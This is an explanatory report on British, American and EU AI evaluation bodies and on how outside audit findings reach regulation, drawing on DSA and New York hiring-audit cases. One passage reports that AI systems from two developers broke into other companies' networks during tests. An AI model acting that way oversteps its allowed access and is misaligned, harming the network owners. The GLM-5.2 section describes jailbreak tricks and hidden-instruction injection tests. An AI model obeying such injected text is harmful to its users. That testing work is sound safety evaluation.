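# Government AI evaluation bodies and the use of outside audit findings in regulation

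## What government AI evaluation bodies are and how they differ from regulators

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. Britain opened the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States founded an institute of the same name that year. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the European Union, the AI Office does this work as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. All three deal with the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The British and American institutes look mainly for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical or biological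 weapon.

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make binding rules, demand information or impose penalties. Some agencies both test and regulate. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke gave the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The American and British AI institutes test models but cannot impose requirements on the companies that make them. The AI Office can both test models and enforce rules.

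### Why governments began to test models themselves

In 2023 most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament, gives this as one of the main reasons for creating a public tester. Companies also had no common standard for the quality of their safety work. Some tests involve national security and require secret knowledge that only a government has. Ministers also thought they could not write sensible policy for a technology their own officials did not understand. They gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

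The paper came out in the same month as the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration. According to AISI's later account, a smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. No law required this cooperation.

Critics still object that company tests cannot be verified. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* described safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, since two governments now test models as well, though they need the company's consent to do so before a release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, governments can test it more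 freely because anyone with enough computing power can do so.

### From access to report

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British institute AISI in October 2024, describes how AISI runs its evaluations. The institute first chooses which models to test, since it cannot test them all. It concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough guide.

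Evaluators need access to more than the public version of a model, because that version may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. So they ask for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, and for the means to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. They also want to talk to the company's own testers. American practice is similar. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or no safeguards. NIST is the federal measurement agency that houses CAISI, the American evaluation body, which had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

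The tests range from cheap to expensive. At the cheap end, software asks the model large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. Other automated tests give the model tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get harmful help out of the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

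AISI sorted these methods into three tiers. The first consists of light, automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, a second tier with more manual work takes another week or two. The third and most thorough tier can last several weeks. Because a company may be about to release the model, the institute writes its methods and a draft report before it gets access. AISI did not claim to know how often a light test misses something a longer one would catch. It also could not be sure of drawing out everything a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

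The last step is to report the results to the developer, ideally before release, while the developer can still improve its safeguards. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) set out plans to publish only some results and to keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The institute did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate and took no responsibility for developers' release decisions. It also declined to call any system "safe", and later in 2024 it still considered the science too immature to certify systems as safe.

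NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what evaluation bodies produce. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading models did it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

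The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The evaluators cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms, and had been built with a way in. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also rested on a single benchmark. The finding about its safeguards would matter to anyone deciding whether to make the weights public, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot add protections or delay the release.

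### Audits, standards, guidance and binding rules

An audit is an independent check of a company's models, controls or claims against a stated criterion. For example, if a developer promises in its safety policy to run certain tests before every release, an outside firm can audit the developer by checking its records to see whether it ran them. The Kimi K3 assessment was an evaluation, not an audit, because nobody had set a criterion for the model to meet.

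A technical standard is a document in which specialists, usually through a standards organisation, agree on terms, methods or requirements. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. NIST says methods for testing AI are among the subjects that urgently need standards, and it describes the American approach to writing standards as led by the private sector.

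Guidance is advice from a public authority that nobody has to follow. In January 2026 the American institute released a draft on automated tests of language models, with advice on how to choose a test, run it and report the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as a step towards "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices. The newest draft, on uplift, came out on 24 November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

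A binding rule is one that people must obey by law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) described an example in August, a change to EU law that made AI systems illegal from 2 December 2026 if they generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. The American advice on testing would also become binding on companies if a legislature wrote it into a statute.

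### The three bodies side by side

The American institute belongs to NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the institute's first change of name in June 2025, included voluntary agreements with developers and help for industry with voluntary standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists both in the institute's mission. The British institute, AISI, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and is much larger. AISI reports that it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while ABC News reports that the American institute has $10 million a year. The extra money pays for staff and computing power but does not give AISI legal authority.

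The AI Office is different because it is responsible for both developing tests for general-purpose models and investigating possible breaches of the rules on them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave it both tasks. The rules are in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, treat any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office acts with the Commission's legal authority. The enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

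| | US institute (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent organisation | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology |
| Legal basis | Decision of the Department of Commerce | Government policy, in a paper to Parliament of November 2023 | Commission decision of January 2024, and the AI Act |
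| Power to demand access to a model | None; companies agree to give it | None; companies agree to give it | Yes, including to source code |
| Power to penalise | None | None | Yes; the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

An evaluator's lack of legal powers can be useful, because a company may well speak more freely to a tester that cannot fine it. In 2023 the UK government noted that developers had no clear channel for telling the state what they knew, and that competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. It hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. But a company can also stop sharing information whenever it likes, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that the evaluator will provide an independent check.

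### How binding rules come about

In the United States, a binding federal rule begins with a statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs. The statute may bind companies directly or authorise an agency to work out the details, and an agency cannot make rules without that authority. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually has to publish its proposal, take public comments, consider them and explain the final rule. Courts expect it to answer the significant comments and can strike the rule down if it does not. Once an agency has proposed a rule, a researcher with a relevant finding about an AI model could therefore file it as a comment and have some claim to a reply. NIST's calls for comment on its drafts look similar, but they lead to voluntary guidance, and NIST has no such duty to answer. For its January draft, NIST took comments by email and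 did not plan to publish them.

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt it. If the law is a regulation, like the AI Act, it applies directly in every member state. The AI Act took from April 2021 to June 2024 to pass, and Parliament and Council have already amended it once, in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026). The Commission itself adopts two kinds of lower-level act. Delegated acts supplement or change less essential parts of a law, and Parliament or Council can block them. Implementing acts settle how to apply the law, and a committee of national representatives votes on the drafts. *Article 92* of the AI Act (reproduced by the European Commission) calls for implementing acts on how the AI Office should run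 its evaluations and choose independent experts for them. Codes and standards fill in the practical detail. Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act, and the Commission can ask the European standards organisations to write technical standards. The AI Office helps to prepare most of these rules as well as testing the models.

If a university researcher found that a new model's safeguards failed and emailed the result to all three bodies, the British and American institutes could repeat the test and talk to the company. The AI Office could also open an investigation. But being able to act on the email does not oblige any of them to do so, or even to reply.

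## What it means for an audit finding to feed into regulation

An audit finding feeds into regulation only if it has at least one of four effects. It can help show whether a company is meeting an existing legal duty, lead an authority to open an enforcement case, shape a technical standard or guidance on which a law relies, or lead lawmakers or an agency to change the rule itself. Receiving or even publishing a finding is not enough, because a regulator can do both without changing anything for the company concerned.

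### The intrusion case

Suppose a developer releases a model and states in its published safety report that the model cannot break into a computer network without human help. An outside evaluator buys the same paid access as any customer, builds a practice network, gives the model common hacking tools and lets it work alone. In several attempts, the model gets from a first foothold to the machine that holds the most sensitive data. We will call this hypothetical the intrusion case.

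The evaluator did not need the developer's cooperation, though the developer's terms of use may forbid such a test. The result also contradicts a specific public statement, so others can repeat the test to check which is right. One clean success is enough to disprove a claim that a model "cannot" do something. The developer could still reasonably reply that the practice network was too easy, that the success was mostly due to the evaluator's tools, or that the product now uses a different model under the same name. An authority would want to settle these points before relying on the finding.

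Whether the finding is evidence of a breach depends on the law, which can differ between countries. If a law obliges developers to report accurately on what their models can do, the finding suggests that this developer broke it. If there is no such law, the report is still wrong, but the developer may not have broken any rule about AI.

Enforcement also requires officials to decide to act. They have to open a case, demand documents from the developer and hear its side, and the case may end in a fine, an order or no action. An authority with convincing evidence may never open a case because it has few staff or other priorities. It may also open one on a tip with little evidence behind it and drop it later.

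An audit finding could also affect standards. The people who write testing methods might read it and decide that a developer must give its model proper tools before reporting that the model cannot hack. That requirement would have legal force only if a law relies on the document that contains it. EU law relies on the Code of Practice in this way, but no law relies on the American institute's advice on testing.

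An audit finding has its widest effect when it leads to a change in a rule, because the change binds every developer the rule covers. For example, a legislature might require an outside test before any company can claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A rule change is also the hardest effect to trace to one finding, since legislators rarely record which evidence changed their minds.

Outside findings can have real consequences without any of this. The developer in the intrusion case might correct its report out of embarrassment, or a bank might stop buying the model, but both would be acting by choice.

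### When an American agency has to answer

Some laws give an authority a duty to respond, meaning it must answer a finding or comment and give reasons. The best-known American example is an agency's duty to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. Courts built this duty on the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that agencies give a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. The Act does not state the duty explicitly. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the chance to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points. The court considered a point significant if it was relevant to the decision and would require a change in the proposal if the agency accepted it. The Supreme Court restated the duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

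If an agency fails to address a significant point, a court can block its rule, at least temporarily. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency had calculated pollution limits for industry in 23 states together. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan during the lawsuit because it thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. (The case arose under the Clean Air Act, which applies much the same test.) The dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough during the comment period. An outside evaluator who wants an answer should therefore specify which part of a proposal the finding undermines.

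An agency might propose to exempt a model from outside testing whenever its developer reports that the model cannot hack. The evaluator in the intrusion case could file its result as a comment, and the agency would have to explain why the exemption still made sense. But the agency could reply that the practice network was unrealistic and adopt the rule unchanged. A court would then ask whether that explanation was reasonable, which is much easier for the agency to show than that it was right.

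The duty also starts only when an agency proposes a rule. Anyone can petition an agency to propose one, and an agency that refuses must briefly explain why, but courts seldom overturn a refusal. Decisions not to enforce are harder still to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review them. In that case, prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, because the agency had approved those drugs only for medical purposes, and it declined.

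Transport safety has a stricter arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes and other accidents but cannot make safety rules for airlines or railways. Its page *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." Congress gave those recommendations some weight in section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply formally in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for any planned action and detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary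 also sends Congress a yearly report on refusals and unfinished work, with an explanation for each missed deadline.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) added procedures of its own in an order that took effect on 28 July and replaced one from 1994. The order shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB marks as urgent. It also requires each of the department's agencies to meet NTSB representatives at least quarterly and to report serious disagreements, including deadlocks over regulatory costs, to the Secretary's office. A later Secretary could drop these additions with another order, but only Congress can change the 90-day deadline. The order's language is also slightly softer, letting an agency "identify barriers" where the statute lets the Secretary "refuse".

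The Secretary of Transportation can satisfy section 1135 without improving safety. The NTSB has asked for years that infants on airliners travel in their own restraints instead of on a parent's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Secretary's department, decided in 2005 not to require this. It reasoned that some families would drive instead of buying another ticket, and driving is more dangerous. The NTSB disagreed but could only keep asking. Still, the FAA had to put its reasoning on the record, where others could challenge it.

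Section 1135 requires the Secretary to reply to the NTSB but not to private researchers, even if they send the same analysis of the same crash. The NTSB also has legal powers to collect evidence about an accident, while the evaluator in the intrusion case has only a customer account. A legislature that wanted to copy this arrangement for AI would have to decide whose findings require a reply.

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

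The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires large companies to pay for annual audits. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI will also need an auditor. That auditor will check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the DSA, not whether the model can break into networks.

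Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company hires an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with the DSA and give an opinion in a written report. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor adds recommendations, and the company has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. A company that rejects a recommendation must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company sends the audit report and the implementation report to the Commission and its national regulator, and also publishes them. For example, the social network X, formerly Twitter, issued its reply to an audit report of 1 September in September 2025 (X, 2025).

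Article 37 places this duty to respond on the company. It does not require the Commission to answer the auditor or to act on an unfavorable report.

The first audits were weak in several ways. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of the reports that 19 companies published at the end of 2024. Big accounting firms wrote most of them. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, and KPMG audited TikTok. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company and might turn up contrary evidence. Holznagel found no legal basis for such gaps, which also leave the Commission without an audit opinion on the duties it is most worried about.

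EY had also agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook, not to offer opinions on how to interpret the law, and often used Meta's own definitions instead. For instance, the DSA requires a company to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. An audit on these terms can show whether Meta handles complaints within 72 hours, but not whether that is fast enough under the DSA. For YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel argued that auditors have to interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree with one another, and it is hard to see how else they could assess compliance.

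According to Holznagel, X's 2024 auditor, the consulting firm FTI, did better. It examined how X assessed its risks even though the Commission had an open case on the subject, and it recorded shortcomings. But X's 2025 audit gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

### What the Commission did with an audit

The Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. It found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public database of advertisements did not work properly and that it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The Commission did not publish the decision. *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026, which gave the public a rare chance to see how a regulator used an audit.

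X cited the audit in its defence because its auditor had reached a positive conclusion about the database. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value", and it used details from the same audit against X. The DSA requires companies to let outside software query the database through an API. The auditors received an error when they tried this, and the Commission wrote that this finding alone pointed to a breach. It also quoted the auditors' view that the average user would find the search results too difficult to work with.

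So the audit counted as evidence that the company had not complied, even though it concluded that the company had. This may give companies a reason to prefer auditors who test very little, since a positive opinion offers them limited protection and a failed test can hurt them.

The Commission's case against X began before the audit. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) followed in late August.

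Studies not ordered under Article 37 reached the Commission sooner. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a French research institute, had records of 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. He searched X's advertising database for some of them and found 5,768 of 11,045 (52.2%) in a sample covering large advertisers, and 58% in a random sample of 250. The Commission concluded that the search results omitted roughly half of the advertisements that should have been in the database. It also used a study by the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst, which had tested the advertising databases of several platforms.

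X objected that the Mozilla study was not designed to assess legal compliance. The Commission answered that it could rely on any relevant evidence, whatever its original purpose. That answer is encouraging for anyone in the position of the evaluator in the intrusion case, although it concerns a different law from the AI Act. The Commission also tested the database itself and described those trials as the most important evidence. Outside studies may have the most effect when they show officials what to test themselves.

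Audits have a larger role in making X fix the problems. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X had six months to improve its database and researchers' access. An independent auditor will then check the changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations, whereas in an ordinary yearly audit it could refuse one and give reasons. The national regulators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, thought X's arrangements for this audit were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points for X to take into account.

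The role of audits in other cases is less clear. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, counted two more fines up to July 2026, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, both online marketplaces. The European Commission's short notice of the second fine, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention an audit, though the full decision might. But as Fabbri (2026) pointed out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission has not published the legal records of its DSA investigations, so auditors may never learn whether their reports helped to start a case.

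### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that score or select candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

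The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city checks only whether the audit exists. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 still complies if it publishes the result and gives the notices, although a rejected candidate might use that number in a lawsuit under discrimination law.

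The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle, among other things, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool in quite different ways and both satisfy the law.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only when a tool largely drives the decision, and the city defined this narrowly. An employer that concludes its recruiters give more weight to other things can publish nothing, without explaining why. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, roughly as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, both under 5%.

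These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law does not cover. Nobody outside the company can tell, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

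In the next important audit, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who can audit city agencies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit and criticised the department's handling of complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

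The difference suggests that enforcement problems at least partly explain the students' low count. But the Comptroller's staff faced the same difficulty as the students, so they could identify only possible violations. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

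*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department committed to adopt most of them. The department can handle complaints better and check more employers on its own initiative, but the city would have to change the law or its rules to stop employers from deciding privately that the law does not cover them.

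## The US institute's mandate and the classified testing beside it

Congress has never passed a law setting up the American institute, so its tasks depend on whoever runs the Department of Commerce. The department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Biden had just signed an executive order on safe AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. President Trump withdrew this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the Commerce Department kept the institute.

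The institute's first agreements with developers gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some leading developers.

### From AISI to CAISSI

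In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a list of six tasks. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long held innovators back in the name of national security. The list focuses the institute's evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Department of Commerce did not define "demonstrable", but a tester can measure all three examples by giving a model a task and seeing how far it gets. The list does not mention bias or models that pursue their own goals. The institute went on testing models, although many people had expected it to drop testing in favour of speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

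The next name change followed the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Other agencies are changing their vocabulary too. NASA, for example, is updating its communications because of the order, according to a notice on its explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

The institute's tasks hardly changed. NIST's page for CAISI repeats Lutnick's list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", but no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. The page gives no budget or staff numbers. The figure of $10 million a year comes from ABC News, which also reports that staff have left.

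The institute's leadership changed several times in 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

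In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

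In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics worry that political staff could change or hold back findings to please the AI industry. Others think the institute could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, and without a statute defining the director's independence, critics and a future director would have little law to appeal to.

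### The six tasks

CAISSI's first task is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This work includes the November draft on uplift and NIST AI 800-3, which argues that test results are sounder when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse them. The institute has also published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents while training or testing a model. That advice came out after AI systems from two American developers broke into other companies' networks during tests last summer.

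The institute also makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, so it can work with outside testers as well as the companies they test. For example, it has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data and AI models without exposing them. The institute also leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security.

Two more tasks concern foreign competition. CAISI compares American systems with those of "adversary" countries and tracks how widely people adopt foreign ones. It also checks adversaries' systems for foreign influence and security flaws, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. For all of this it is supposed to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

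Finally, CAISSI represents American interests abroad. Its instructions are to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This task could conflict with testing. If CAISSI found that an American model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, the AI Office in Brussels might want that finding for an investigation, while CAISSI would have instructions to resist European rules it considered unnecessary. The instructions leave CAISSI room to accept necessary rules, but its superiors in Washington decide which rules are necessary.

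None of the six tasks requires CAISI to publish its model evaluations. It is also not instructed to advise on binding rules for American developers or to respond to outside findings.

### What developers agree to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

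Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, although CAISI is tasked with leading only unclassified evaluations. According to NIST, the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what the models can do.

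If CAISI found before release that a model could break into a network without human help, it could warn the developer and other agencies. But the developer could still release the model, even before CAISI finished testing it.

It is also hard for outsiders to learn what the companies promised. Transformer reports that, also in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three agreements and gave no explanation. The removal does not cancel the agreements, but it suggests that the department did not feel obliged to keep the public informed.

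### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, so CAISI needed no agreement to test it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how evaluators downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

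The evaluators ran nine benchmarks and compared the results with those of leading American models. They switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests. The table gives five of the nine results, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's V8 software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
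| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench is the V8 test that the British and American institutes later used on Kimi K3. It has 16 kinds of "flag" for steps ranging from crashing the program to running code of the model's choice. A model's score is the share of available flags it captures. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, at 24%, in the joint report on Kimi K3, so a gap of two or three points between models probably means little. GLM-5.2 was at least 17 points behind the American models.

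The results also show why a government might want tests of its own. GLM-5.2 was about level with the American models on the public science and mathematics benchmarks, but far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Developers cannot train a model on tasks they have never seen, so PortBench is probably a better guide to how a model handles new work. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. However, Z.ai cannot check a private benchmark for mistakes.

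CAISI combined its results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

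GLM-5.2's safeguards did well in some tests and badly in others. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when evaluators used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that had it build working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Evaluators also tried to hijack the model while it worked by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of the 31 publicly known attacks they tried succeeded. CAISI cautioned that, whatever the model scores, anyone running it on their own computers can remove its refusals.

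CAISI has reached similar conclusions about other Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American developers in performance, cost, security and adoption. In spring 2026 CAISI placed the newer DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI has instructions to promote American dominance, which gives it a reason to find that American models lead. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is still fairly convincing, because it includes results in the Chinese model's favour and describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat many of the tests.

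### Test results in federal purchasing

The US government both tests and buys AI, so it can act on a poor result without new regulation. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys many goods and services for the rest of the government. According to NIST, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform that gives federal staff access to AI models.

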